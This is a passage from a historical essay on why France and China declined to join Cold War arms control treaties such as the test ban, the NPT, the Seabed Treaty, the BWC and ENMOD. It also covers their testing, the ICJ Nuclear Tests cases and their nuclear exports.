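Unlike France, these four countries had no nuclear weapons and took part in the Geneva committee. Ogbu told the First Committee that Nigeria felt privileged to have contributed to the negotiations, and he praised the co-chairmen for trying to accommodate other delegations. Governments that had won changes to the draft had some reason to defend it. France had given up the chance to win changes when it left its seat empty. Vinci hoped that governments outside the talks would join them, and Sen asked for concrete steps to bring in France and the People's Republic of China.

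### Biological weapons and environmental modification

France's usual objection to the Biological Weapons Convention is that it lacks verification. The convention has no inspectors, and a government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. This objection fits with the criticism of control that the academy attributes to France on the Seabed Treaty. The objection is also unrelated to nuclear weapons, so it is one of the better reasons to think that France had real objections to the texts.

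But the convention still had no inspectors when France joined it in 1984. Either the French government had changed its mind about how much verification mattered, or it had never considered the lack of verification an absolute bar to joining. As a permanent member of the Security Council, France could also veto any Council investigation, including one into its own conduct.

It is unclear why France abstained on ENMOD in 1976. The treaty would have required little of France. ENMOD followed the disclosure that American forces had seeded clouds over Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to flood enemy supply routes, and France is not known to have had a comparable programme.

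The Belgian peace research institute GRIP published *COP 21, ENMOD and the 6th November* around the time of the 2015 Paris climate conference. The article calls France's absence from ENMOD a "French exception". France, Croatia, Latvia and Malta were then the only EU members that had neither signed nor ratified the treaty, and France and Israel were the only nuclear-armed states outside it. The article urges France to join but gives no official reason for its absence. France has still not joined.

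France would gain something by joining, because ENMOD protects only its parties. But GRIP also says that the parties have neglected the agreement. They have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General asked them whether they wanted a third. Ten favourable replies would have been enough to convene one, but only Uruguay was in favour. The United States and Britain replied that they saw no need. A French government with no strong feelings about ENMOD would have had little reason to spend parliamentary time on it.

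### The naval academy's case against joining now

The Académie de marine study is the fullest recent French argument about either of the two treaties France has still not joined, though it is not a statement of government policy. The academy wrote it soon after France's Ministry of the Armed Forces published a strategy for the deep seabed. It considered whether France should now join the Seabed Treaty and recommended against it, on the grounds that the treaty was obsolete.

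Its legal argument starts from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982 and France ratified in 1996. The Seabed Treaty defines its 12-mile zone by reference to a 1958 convention. For countries made up of islands, such as Indonesia, this makes it unclear where the ban on weapons begins, because the 1982 convention created special rules for the waters between their islands, which push the 12-mile limit further out to sea. France would have a smaller problem, since it no longer treats the 1958 convention as the right reference.

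The academy also argues that the 1982 convention has made most of the Seabed Treaty unnecessary. The convention reserves the seabed beyond all national continental shelves for "exclusively peaceful purposes", which the academy takes to rule out nuclear weapons there already.

This legal case is weaker than the word "obsolete" suggests. The academy finds no flagrant inconsistency between the two texts and accepts that France could deal with the outdated reference by attaching an interpretative declaration, as governments often do when they join a treaty. Its reading of "peaceful purposes" is also open to dispute, because naval powers have generally taken the phrase to forbid aggression, not all military activity. A treaty that names nuclear weapons avoids this dispute over what the phrase covers.

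The academy also concedes that the Seabed Treaty still adds something on national continental shelves, from 12 miles offshore to 200 or sometimes 350, though it calls this addition marginal. But these shelves include much of the world's shallower seabed, where fixed weapons would probably be easiest to install and maintain.

The academy then says the question is more political than legal. If France joined, governments opposed to nuclear weapons would ask why it had chosen this disarmament treaty and not others. The treaty is also vague, little known and poorly equipped to settle disputes, and its parties have shown little interest in improving it. Above all ("et surtout"), the academy says, other countries might interpret accession as a change in France's nuclear deterrence doctrine.

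The academy is concerned about the signal that joining would send, and does not claim that France wants to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. If it is right that the signal matters most, correcting the treaty's references to the law of the sea would not be enough to persuade France to join.

The study instead proposes an international agreement on the security of the seabed, centred on the cables and pipelines that cross it. The agreement would forbid attacks on cables on the high seas and make coastal states responsible for the cables and pipelines in waters they control. The study also warns that the anchors of artificial islands can damage cables and that the islands could hide surveillance equipment.

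The agreement would supplement the 1982 convention without reopening it, as an agreement on deep-sea mining did in 1994. The academy expects this to take a long time, because the armed forces would first have to persuade France's politicians and diplomats, then the European Union, and finally the UN, which is more interested in the marine environment than in strategy.

Undersea cables are a more immediate problem for France than nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. France would also help write the proposal, which would leave French nuclear forces out of the discussion.

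### Which treaties would have limited the French force

In its simplest form, the rival explanation for all these refusals is that the treaties would have limited France's independent nuclear force.

The test ban clearly would have limited France's weapons program, since France still wanted to test in the atmosphere. The NPT would not have limited the weapons, but it would have restricted French exports, because its parties may supply nuclear materials and equipment to non-nuclear countries only under international inspection. Bérard's promise that France would behave like a party should have covered this rule too, so nothing in his speech suggests that France objected to it.

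The Seabed Treaty would not have prohibited anything France is known to have wanted for its nuclear force. The treaty bans weapons fixed to the seabed but does not restrict submarines moving through the water above, such as those France was building to carry nuclear missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention does not cover nuclear weapons. ENMOD bans the "deliberate manipulation of natural processes", which does not describe an ordinary nuclear strike.

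So this simple version explains the test ban well, the NPT partly, and the other three refusals poorly. A broader version explains more. France may have wanted to avoid any agreement that implied other governments could set rules for its deterrent, even harmless ones. The academy's worry about signals is an argument of this kind, and a treaty that opened the way to further negotiations could have caused similar concern in 1970. But almost any refusal would fit the broader version, which weakens it as an explanation.

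The other nuclear bans France accepted provide a partial check on its stated reasons. As the Académie de marine points out, all five nuclear powers joined the Antarctic Treaty, which forbids military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. France was one of the twelve countries that negotiated the treaty in 1959, and it signed ten weeks before its first nuclear test. It also joined the Outer Space Treaty. So France was willing to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and orbit under treaties it had helped write, but it would not sign a similar ban for the seabed that it had not helped write.

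This is the best evidence in the French record that authorship mattered, but it is not conclusive. France claimed part of Antarctica, and the Antarctic Treaty protected that claim from challenge while the treaty lasted. France had also launched its own satellite in 1965, and the Outer Space Treaty gave it rights as a country with a space programme. The Seabed Treaty offered France no comparable benefit.

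## The reasons China gave and the charge of superpower collusion

China was much blunter than France. On 31 July 1963, five days before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban, the Chinese government publicly denounced it. Taiwan Today, a Taiwanese publication hostile to Beijing, quoted the government as calling it "unthinkable" to join "this dirty fraud". Its main objection was that the treaty separated an end to testing from a ban on the weapons themselves. China argued that the three nuclear powers could go on making, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons, and that the treaty would make this look legitimate.

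Chinese officials and newspapers made similar accusations against later agreements until at least 1976. They accused the superpowers of collusion, saying that Washington and Moscow were using joint treaties to keep their own weapons and restrict everyone else. They claimed that the treaties preserved a nuclear monopoly, banned only what the two powers did not need, distracted people from real disarmament, were drafted without China, and helped the Soviet Union against China. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

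### How the charge developed

China's campaign against the test ban began before the statement. The New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Blackmail* reported from Tokyo on 29 July that a Chinese broadcast had cited a speech in which President Kennedy told Americans that the treaty would help their country keep its nuclear strength. The broadcast presented this as proof that the United States wanted to continue "nuclear blackmail".

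China's diplomats used the same language in private. The United States and China had no embassies in each other's capitals, so their ambassadors to Poland held talks in Warsaw. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) is the American account of their meeting on 7 August. China's ambassador, Wang Bingnan, opened by saying that the nuclear powers could use the test ban to consolidate their monopoly, and that it legalised American underground tests while "binding hands of peace-loving countries".

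The similarity between China's public and private statements is only weak evidence that its leaders believed the charge, because Wang was following instructions and speaking to the government he was accusing. Records of the leaders discussing the treaty among themselves would be better evidence.

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, the Chinese Government (1964) again called the test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It said that American nuclear threats had forced China to build the bomb in self-defence, and that China would not have needed it if other countries had accepted a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

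China next attacked the NPT. On 13 June 1968, the day after the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, a commentator in Renmin Ribao (People's Daily), the Communist Party's newspaper, called it a "thoroughly unequal treaty". Chinese readers would have recognised the phrase, because "unequal treaties" was their name for the agreements that foreign powers had imposed on China in the nineteenth century. Peking Review (1968), a weekly that Beijing published for foreign readers, carried the article in English.

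The commentator complained that the text let the United States and the Soviet Union go on producing nuclear weapons and adding bases, without committing them to refrain from using these weapons against countries that had none. He also objected that it restricted those countries' civilian use of nuclear energy, and he thought the text even worse than the test ban.

After Beijing entered the UN, its delegates could make the argument there. In August 1972 New Zealand proposed that the UN's seabed committee condemn all nuclear tests. China's delegate, Chen Chih-fang, replied that asking only for an end to testing "precisely suits the needs of the superpowers" (Peking Review, *U.N. Sea-Bed Committee Ends Session*, 1972). His government had said almost exactly the same thing nine years earlier.

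### What Washington and Moscow replied

A newspaper report from August 1963, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, quotes an American spokesman who called the test ban "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone". China had also alleged that the two superpowers had agreed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The spokesman said that stopping them was American policy, but that the United States had no specific agreement with Moscow about it.

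He was right that no such agreement existed, but China had correctly seen where the two governments were heading. Four years later, they submitted identical drafts of the NPT.

The Soviet Union replied at much greater length, since China was accusing it of betrayal. The CIA's *Bloc Survey* (1963) records that Beijing accused Soviet leaders of betraying the Soviet people and other socialist countries, and that Moscow called the Chinese statement "impudent" on 3 August. The two governments kept exchanging long statements into late September.

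In its second reply, the Soviet government argued that a bomb would be useless to China. According to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, it said that China was not yet "ready to produce nuclear arms in any quantity" and that making two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy. It also accused Chinese leaders of not caring how far nuclear weapons spread among capitalist countries. This was the better argument, because if China had been allowed to build a bomb, it would have been hard to deny the same right to West Germany, which the Soviet Union feared far more than most new nuclear powers.

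But neither argument rebutted the charge that the treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. Moscow nearly confirmed that charge by telling China that it did not need its own nuclear weapons.

China and the Soviet Union were also competing to lead the world's communist parties and to win over newly independent countries. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), which answered a Chinese statement of 1 September, appeared first in Moscow newspapers and then as a sixpenny booklet in London. This rivalry gave both governments reason to exaggerate, and it gave China reason to discuss treaties in terms that would appeal to countries without nuclear weapons.

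### A monopoly with a place for China

The NPT supports much of what the commentator said about inequality, since it did not forbid the five recognised nuclear powers from using their weapons against countries that had renounced them. His complaint about civilian energy was weaker, because the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, though it requires only the countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

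"Monopoly" was nevertheless an odd word to use in 1968, since the commentator himself wrote that the two superpowers' monopoly "was broken long ago". The NPT would have let China keep its bomb while preventing India and Japan from building one, so a Chinese government that cared only about its own arsenal would have had some reason to welcome the treaty.

China's refusal of the NPT is therefore better evidence of a political objection than its refusal of the test ban is. The objection may have been sincere, or China may have wanted the goodwill of countries that the treaty would bind, and the commentary would have read much the same in either case.

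The test ban applied the same rule to every party, but by August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had each carried out about 200 tests in the atmosphere, while China had carried out none. A country testing for the first time would also find it harder to work underground. As China said, the ban would have preserved the two superpowers' advantage.

For the test ban, the charge of monopoly is not really an alternative to the explanation based on China's weapons programme. China openly connected the two in its *Statement of the PRC 7 Oct 1969 Regarding Border Dispute* (1969), saying that it was developing nuclear weapons "for defence and for breaking the nuclear monopoly". A treaty that stopped the Chinese programme would have helped to preserve that monopoly, so Beijing could object on both grounds.

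### Bans on what the authors could spare

The Indian journalist Girilal Jain also argued, in *Russo-American Duopoly. Implications of Non-Proliferation*, that the superpowers had kept the tests they needed. He accepted that they had disagreed about inspections in 1963, but thought they also left underground testing legal because they wanted to develop anti-missile missiles and improve their existing weapons. Consistent with this view, the United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after it signed the treaty.

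However, the Moscow talks failed to produce a complete ban because Khrushchev refused to allow inspections, so they do not show that the superpowers planned to keep underground testing. Jain wrote that the superpowers' disagreements had helped them both "by design or accident", but only design would be collusion.

The claim fits the seabed treaty better. Neither superpower had nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor, and the treaty did not restrict the submarines and surveillance equipment they already had. ENMOD's high threshold also left both superpowers considerable freedom.

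The Biological Weapons Convention only partly fits China's charge of fraud, which was that the superpowers wrote rules they could easily obey. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme afterwards, so the convention did ban something that one of the superpowers wanted. China could fairly have called the Soviet conduct a fraud, but of a different kind from the one it alleged.

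The NPT also required a concession from the United States. It had been considering a nuclear fleet that NATO allies, including West Germany, would own and operate together. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed this, and Washington dropped the idea, although by then few of the allies wanted it.

### Whether the treaties delayed disarmament

The *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) did promise more than a test ban. Its preamble gives the original parties' "principal aim" as an agreement on general and complete disarmament as soon as possible. No such agreement followed, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

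Supporters of the treaties were disappointed too. Belgium had signed the NPT in 1968 and was urging other governments to join. Its delegate, Mr. Merenne, told the First Committee on 14 November 1974 that the agreements between Washington and Moscow on strategic weapons had "barely begun" the process of ending the nuclear arms race (UN General Assembly, *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand and Seventeenth Meeting*, 1974).

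But China also claimed that the treaties distracted from disarmament, which implies that the superpowers would have disarmed sooner without them. There is little evidence of that. In 1963 they could not even agree on how to verify a complete test ban.

The treaties could plausibly have delayed disarmament by weakening public protest. Much of the protest against nuclear weapons before 1963 was about radioactive fallout, and it faded once the superpowers moved their tests underground. A Chinese delegate, Hsia Pu, raised a similar concern in 1972 when he said that banning tests on the seabed would create "a false sense of security". It is much harder to say whether continued protest would have produced disarmament.

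### What exclusion from the drafting explains

China was right that other countries had made the treaties without it, and it had objected to this in advance. Before the test ban, Beijing warned the Soviet government not to accept, on China's behalf, any obligation to refrain from making nuclear weapons. The warning was about both who had the right to decide and whether China could build the bomb.

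Hsia's speech of 27 July 1972, which Peking Review printed at length, lets us distinguish China's objection to being excluded from its other objections. In December 1970, when Beijing had no seat in the General Assembly, the Assembly approved two texts about the seabed within ten days. One was the Seabed Treaty, and the other declared that the deep seabed and its resources were the common heritage of mankind, which no country could claim for itself.

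Hsia mentioned this absence when discussing the declaration, then said that most of its provisions were reasonable and that China agreed in principle to build an international system on them. His reservations were about details, such as whether the system should cover fish as well as minerals. Yet China stayed out of the Seabed Treaty for another 19 years.

So being excluded from the drafting was not enough by itself to make China reject a text. But the declaration had advantages that the treaty lacked. Developing countries had pressed for it, it limited what the superpowers' companies could take from the ocean floor, and it placed no restriction on Chinese weapons. It was also easier to endorse because it was not a treaty. Given these differences, the comparison cannot show whether authorship or content mattered more.

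China also turned down at least one chance to take part in arms talks. In June 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers. France accepted, but China refused to discuss nuclear disarmament without the countries that had no nuclear weapons. The refusal was consistent with China's attacks on private bargaining between Washington and Moscow. It also kept China out of talks in which others could have asked it to limit its own small arsenal.

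### Whether the treaties were aimed at China

American records support part of this claim. On 15 July 1963, as the Moscow talks began, Kennedy told Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought they could limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, and whether Khrushchev would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The American spokesman who denied "collusion against anyone" a few weeks later was right that none had resulted, but his government had sought something close to what China suspected.

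Soviet motives are less clear. Moscow had promised in 1957 to help China build a bomb and withdrew the help in 1959, so it evidently did not want China to have one. But it had other reasons to want the test ban, including saving money and improving relations with Washington. Its main concern in the NPT was West Germany.

The 1968 commentary made the more specific accusation that the NPT was part of an "anti-China plot", in which the superpowers would encircle China by extending nuclear protection to India and other neighbours. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 12 June 1968 from the Permanent Representatives* (1968) shows that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States jointly submitted a draft resolution linked to the treaty. The resolution, which the Council adopted a week later, welcomed the three governments' intention to help any non-nuclear party to the NPT that was attacked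 or threatened with nuclear weapons.

The commentator was probably right that the three sponsors had China in mind. They could veto any Council action against themselves, and of the other two nuclear powers, they had no reason to expect a nuclear attack by France.

He was wrong about the result. India abstained on the NPT and never joined, so it did not qualify for the promised help. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

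China had good reason to fear the Soviet Union in these years. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. In its statement of 7 October, the Chinese government complained that Moscow was portraying it as a country planning nuclear war. The Americans and Soviets submitted their joint draft of the Seabed Treaty in Geneva the same day, probably by coincidence. Beijing would understandably have distrusted anything the two produced together, although nothing in the seabed ban would have made a Soviet attack easier.

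### What China proposed instead

The 1963 statement was also a counter-proposal. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* summarises it. All countries would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile or trade nuclear weapons, and would destroy the existing ones along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them. A world conference of heads of government would discuss this and four first steps:

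- countries would close all their foreign military bases and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad;
- there would be nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific area that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- countries would stop importing and exporting nuclear weapons and the technical information needed to make them;
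- all nuclear tests would end, including those underground.

Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to every head of government on 2 August, in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). Wang had already given Cabot the copy for Washington when the two met five days later.

The plan would have required much less of China than of the United States. China had no foreign bases or nuclear weapons to give up, while the United States would have had to remove the forces its European and Asian allies depended on. The ministry's summary also does not mention inspections, although a disagreement over inspections had just prevented a complete test ban. Chinese leaders can hardly have expected Washington to accept.

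Even so, if other countries had accepted the proposal, China would have had to abandon its own bomb fourteen months before its first explosion. The proposal also let China oppose a popular test ban while claiming to want a stronger one. When China later voted against a complete test ban at the UN, it could say that it had always wanted to end testing only as part of a wider ban.

After its first nuclear test, China proposed a more modest first step. The nuclear powers, and countries about to become nuclear powers, would promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other, countries without them or nuclear-free zones. China also promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. In August 1971, according to The Nanjinger, a local magazine, China again called for a world summit and asked the United States and the Soviet Union to make the same promise, together or separately.

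China gave up little military advantage by making this pledge, because a country with a handful of bombs would be reckless to use them first against a superpower. The same pledge would have been much harder for the United States, which relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Other governments also had no way to check in advance whether China would keep its pledge.

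In January 1994, China gave the other four nuclear powers a draft treaty on no first use, according to China's State Council Information Office's *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005). China renewed the idea thirty years later in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). This persistence suggests that no first use was more than an argument against the test ban.

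China was less committed to holding a world conference. When the Soviet Union proposed one on disarmament in the autumn of 1971, China opposed it unless the nuclear powers first promised not to use nuclear weapons first and withdrew their forces from abroad. These conditions came from China's own programme, but in 1963 it had wanted a conference to discuss such measures, and now it wanted them settled before a conference could begin. The most obvious difference from 1963 was that the Soviet Union was now the sponsor.

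### The seabed and the claims of coastal states

The UN Sea-Bed Committee, where Hsia and Chen spoke in 1972, was preparing a conference on the law of the sea. It mainly dealt with who would control the oceans. Several Latin American countries claimed waters up to 200 miles from their coasts. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted narrower limits and "free transit" for ships through straits, which would let their navies move easily between oceans.

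China supported the coastal states on nearly every point. It opposed free transit and defended coastal states' right to control pollution near their shores. It also joined Algeria, Brazil, Chile, Kuwait and others in sponsoring a resolution to ask companies to stop commercial mining of the deep seabed until there was an international system to govern it.

Some delegates wanted the new system to ban nuclear tests and nuclear weapons on the international seabed. The Seabed Treaty, which had come into force ten weeks earlier, already banned such weapons there. Hsia said that a ban like this was not enough while the superpowers' nuclear-armed ships sailed the world's oceans, and that it would help the superpowers "continue monopolizing nuclear weapons". He proposed instead to prohibit all activities of nuclear-powered submarines, and weapons of every kind, in the international seabed area and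 in the seabed areas of other states.

These rules would have protected coastal states much better than the Seabed Treaty did. Beyond 12 miles, the treaty allowed a foreign navy to place conventional weapons or listening devices on another country's continental shelf. Hsia's proposal would have banned foreign weapons there, and the protected area would have grown whenever a coastal state extended its claim. His second rule was close to the Soviet Union's first proposal of 1969.

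The proposal also suited China, which had launched its first nuclear-powered submarine in December 1970 but had not yet put it into service. The words "other states" would have left China free to operate the submarine in Chinese waters while the American and Soviet fleets lost access to much of the ocean, and neither superpower would have agreed to that.

So by 1972 China's objection to the seabed ban was also about how far coastal states could extend their claims. Joining would have meant accepting a 12-mile line drawn by the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both resisting wider claims. Peru, El Salvador and Ecuador were making such claims, and none of them had voted for the treaty. Joining would have been awkward for China because it was trying to win over countries like these. This explanation is more informative than a general complaint about superpowers because it is specific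 to the seabed. But Hsia was speaking more than a year after the treaty had opened for signature, so the concern may have arisen after China first decided to stay out.

### Why China often did not vote

A government that dislikes a UN resolution can vote against it, abstain or take no part in the vote. The last two have the same effect on the result, because the General Assembly counts only yes and no votes toward a majority. They differ politically, because a country that refuses to vote can say it had nothing to do with the decision, while one that abstains has taken part without choosing a side.

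China explained this practice most clearly in the Security Council. In October 1973 the Council voted to send peacekeepers to the Middle East after the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. China's ambassador, Huang Hua, said his government opposed such forces in principle but would not veto one that the victims of aggression had asked for. China therefore did not take part in the vote, so it neither endorsed the force nor blocked something that friendly governments wanted.

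A similar calculation probably explains why China voted neither for nor against ENMOD in 1976. Many developing countries supported the treaty, but some, including Mexico and Kuwait, opposed it, so a vote either way would have put China against countries whose support it wanted. That same afternoon, China voted against a resolution calling for a complete test ban. It was harder to avoid taking a side on that resolution because it directly challenged China's own testing.

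China was willing to vote on some disarmament measures. In November 1974 its delegate told the First Committee that China would vote for a resolution on making the Indian Ocean a zone of peace. He blamed the region's troubles on "the two super-Powers" and criticized the Soviet fleet more harshly than the American one. The committee's agenda also included a proposed ban on environmental warfare, which became ENMOD. Countries in the region had proposed the Indian Ocean resolution, which would have pushed out foreign navies, so China could support it without endorsing anything written by Washington or Moscow.

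China's missing vote on the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to interpret, because the charge of nuclear monopoly did not fit a treaty that banned the same weapons for everyone. China may still have refused to endorse the treaty because the superpowers had drafted it, but we cannot confirm that from a missing vote.

### From fraud to responsibility

In June 1976, Peking Review (1976) still used the old language in an item on the two superpowers headlined "A Fraud to Cover Up Nuclear Arms Race". Mao Zedong died that September, and his successors gradually adopted a different tone.

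At a UN special session on disarmament in June 1982, Huang Hua, by then foreign minister, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which the other nuclear powers would join in. In 1963 and 1968, Chinese writers had mostly argued that nobody should trust agreements between the superpowers. Huang still placed the burden on the superpowers, but he also named conditions under which China would accept limits.

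China's language had changed a great deal by 2005. In a policy paper that year, its State Council Information Office wrote that the two countries with the largest arsenals had "special and primary" responsibilities for disarmament. The office praised the existing arms control treaties and regretted that too few countries had joined some of them. It also kept several old demands, including complete prohibition, no first use and an equal right for all countries to take part in arms control.

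The treaties that China had called frauds had not changed in the meantime. China may have decided that their faults mattered less, or it may have used the harsh language earlier because such language was useful against Moscow and Washington. Its official statements fit both explanations. The change in language also did not lead quickly to membership, as China joined the NPT almost ten years after Huang's speech.

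## What France and China did while outside the treaties

After the Partial Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in August 1963, France and China carried out 69 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, all of which the treaty would have forbidden. Their conduct was more mixed when measured against the other treaties, and there is very little conduct to examine for the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD.

### Tests in the atmosphere

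*Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm 2000), produced for a Swedish defence laboratory and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists all known nuclear explosions. Its yearly figures add up to these totals.

| Country | Atmospheric and underwater, to August 1963 | Atmospheric and underwater, after August 1963 | Underground, 1964 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 683 |
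| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The first American figure includes the bombs used against Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere from July 1966 to September 1974. *Reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (Buffet, 2026), a French Senate report, counts 46 of these tests. An older count by the Nuclear Weapons Databook Project, which runs to 1988, has 44. China tested in the atmosphere from October 1964 to October 1980, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 23 of these tests. Bergkvist and Ferm write that China tested only in the atmosphere until 1980, but their table shows four earlier underground tests, the first in 1969. China did not publicly rule out a return to atmospheric testing until March 1986.

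For almost three years after the treaty opened for signature, France tested only underground in the Algerian desert, which the treaty allowed. But Algeria had become independent in July 1962, and in the same month the French defence council decided to build a new test centre in Polynesia. This was a year before the Moscow talks, so signing in 1963 would have disrupted an existing French plan. France could clearly test underground, but the hydrogen bomb it exploded in August 1968 was probably too powerful to test safely beneath a small atoll.

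The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 alone, many more than France and China did in the following 17 years. According to *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, the Chinese atmospheric tests had a combined yield of about 22 megatons and the French tests about 10, compared with 247 for the Soviet Union. So the treaty ended most of the fallout even without France and China.

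The remaining tests still did harm. Buffet reports that at least five French tests between 1966 and 1971 produced about ten times as much fallout as the others. In 1974 the French army knew two days in advance that a radioactive cloud was moving towards Tahiti, but nobody told the population to take shelter.

The parties did not comply perfectly either. Between 1966 and 1990, Swedish monitors detected radioactive leaks from six Soviet and two American underground tests, which Bergkvist and Ferm count as violations of the treaty. But the leaks were accidental, and neither superpower resumed testing in the atmosphere.

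### The Nuclear Tests cases

Australia and New Zealand had joined the test ban, but France had not, so they could not sue it for breaking the treaty. When they took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in May 1973, they relied on general international law instead. Australia asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful and to order France to stop. New Zealand asked it to declare that the fallout violated New Zealand's rights.

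France replied within a week to the cases Australia and New Zealand had brought against its nuclear tests. In a letter quoted in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), it called the Court "manifestly not competent" and asked it to drop the case. France sent no lawyers. On 22 June 1973 the Court told France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on either country while the cases continued. France tested again that summer and the next, and in January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

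French policy then changed. On 8 June 1974 the office of the new president, Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move to underground tests once it had finished that summer's series. The president repeated this in a letter to New Zealand's prime minister and at a press conference. His foreign minister said the same to the UN General Assembly, as did his defence minister to journalists.

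The Court decided on 20 December 1974, by nine votes to six, that these statements had bound France in law. Its reasoning, set out in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, had three main steps:

- A government can create a legal obligation for itself by a public declaration, if it intends to be bound. Other governments do not have to accept the declaration or give anything in return, and it need not take any particular form.
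- France had told the whole world that it would stop, and it had to expect other governments to rely on this.
- Australia and New Zealand had wanted the tests to end. Since France now had a duty to end them, there was no dispute left to decide.

The Court therefore never decided whether testing in the atmosphere was unlawful. Australia had argued that the French statements left room for more tests. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had asked for a ruling on legality and that the Court should not have set that request aside.

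In one respect the resulting obligation was stricter than the treaty. Under the text in *Nuclear Weapon Tests Ban* (1963), a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. But the Court held that France could not arbitrarily change its mind. The obligation covered only atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, however. When France announced a new series of underground tests there in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, and the Court refused by twelve votes to three.

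The lawsuit's influence on France is harder to judge. France announced on 8 June that it could move its tests underground because of "the stage reached" in its nuclear programme. Bergkvist and Ferm describe the change as a concession to international criticism. Both explanations are probably true, since France had tested its hydrogen bomb six years earlier and had much less to lose by ending atmospheric tests. China also faced protests, but it had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction and continued atmospheric testing for another six years.

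### French nuclear exports

In 1968 France promised to behave like a party to the NPT. For an exporter, this meant not helping another country to make a bomb and selling only under international inspection. The inspections did not have to cover the buyer's other nuclear plants.

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Its fuel was uranium enriched to about 93 per cent, which is also suitable for a bomb. Israel saw the reactor as a threat and destroyed it in an air raid in June 1981. But Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections, so a party to the treaty could have made the same sale.

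The agreement with Pakistan was more troubling. In March 1976 France approved the sale of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in reactors or bombs. Pakistan had little civilian need for such a plant because it had only one small power reactor. It had not joined the NPT, and India had exploded a nuclear device less than two years earlier. France did require inspections of the plant, as the NPT would have required.

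The United States pressed France and Pakistan to cancel their contract for a reprocessing plant. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more such plants, but it kept this contract. It later proposed a design that would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France stopped work in 1978. By then the French contractor had reportedly handed over much of the original design.

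West Germany joined the NPT in 1975 and that June agreed to sell Brazil, which had not joined, both reprocessing and enrichment technology. This sale was at least as risky as the French one, and West Germany also argued that inspections made it lawful. By that standard, France kept its promise. One could still argue that selling Pakistan a plutonium plant in 1976 amounted to helping it build a bomb, whatever the inspection terms. On that reading, France broke its promise, though many suppliers within the treaty understood the rule less strictly.

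France also helped to write new rules for nuclear exports. After India's nuclear explosion, seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. An earlier suppliers' committee was for NPT parties and had met without France, so a separate group made it easier for France to take part. The group published guidelines in 1978 that asked suppliers to require inspections and to be cautious about selling reprocessing and enrichment plants. France and West Germany resisted a stronger rule that buyers must open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, and France did not accept that condition for its own exports until 1991.

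France had behaved worse before the pledge. From 1957 it helped Israel build the reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona, the basis of the Israeli weapons programme. So France became more careful without joining the NPT, though its exports would probably have been riskier without American pressure.

### Chinese help to Pakistan

China made no promise in 1968. In January 1984, when Premier Zhao Ziyang visited the White House, China told the United States that it did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons.

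The American government already believed otherwise. A State Department paper of June 1983, since declassified, concluded that China had helped Pakistan's effort to develop a nuclear weapon. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, later wrote that in the early 1980s China had supplied a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003–04, it handed over documents for a weapon design it had bought from Khan's network, some of them in Chinese.

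The evidence makes it very likely that China helped Pakistan build a bomb, although China has denied it. Khan had reasons to shift responsibility to others, and intelligence assessments can be wrong. The Libyan documents are stronger evidence because inspectors could examine them, but they do not prove that China's leaders approved the transfer.

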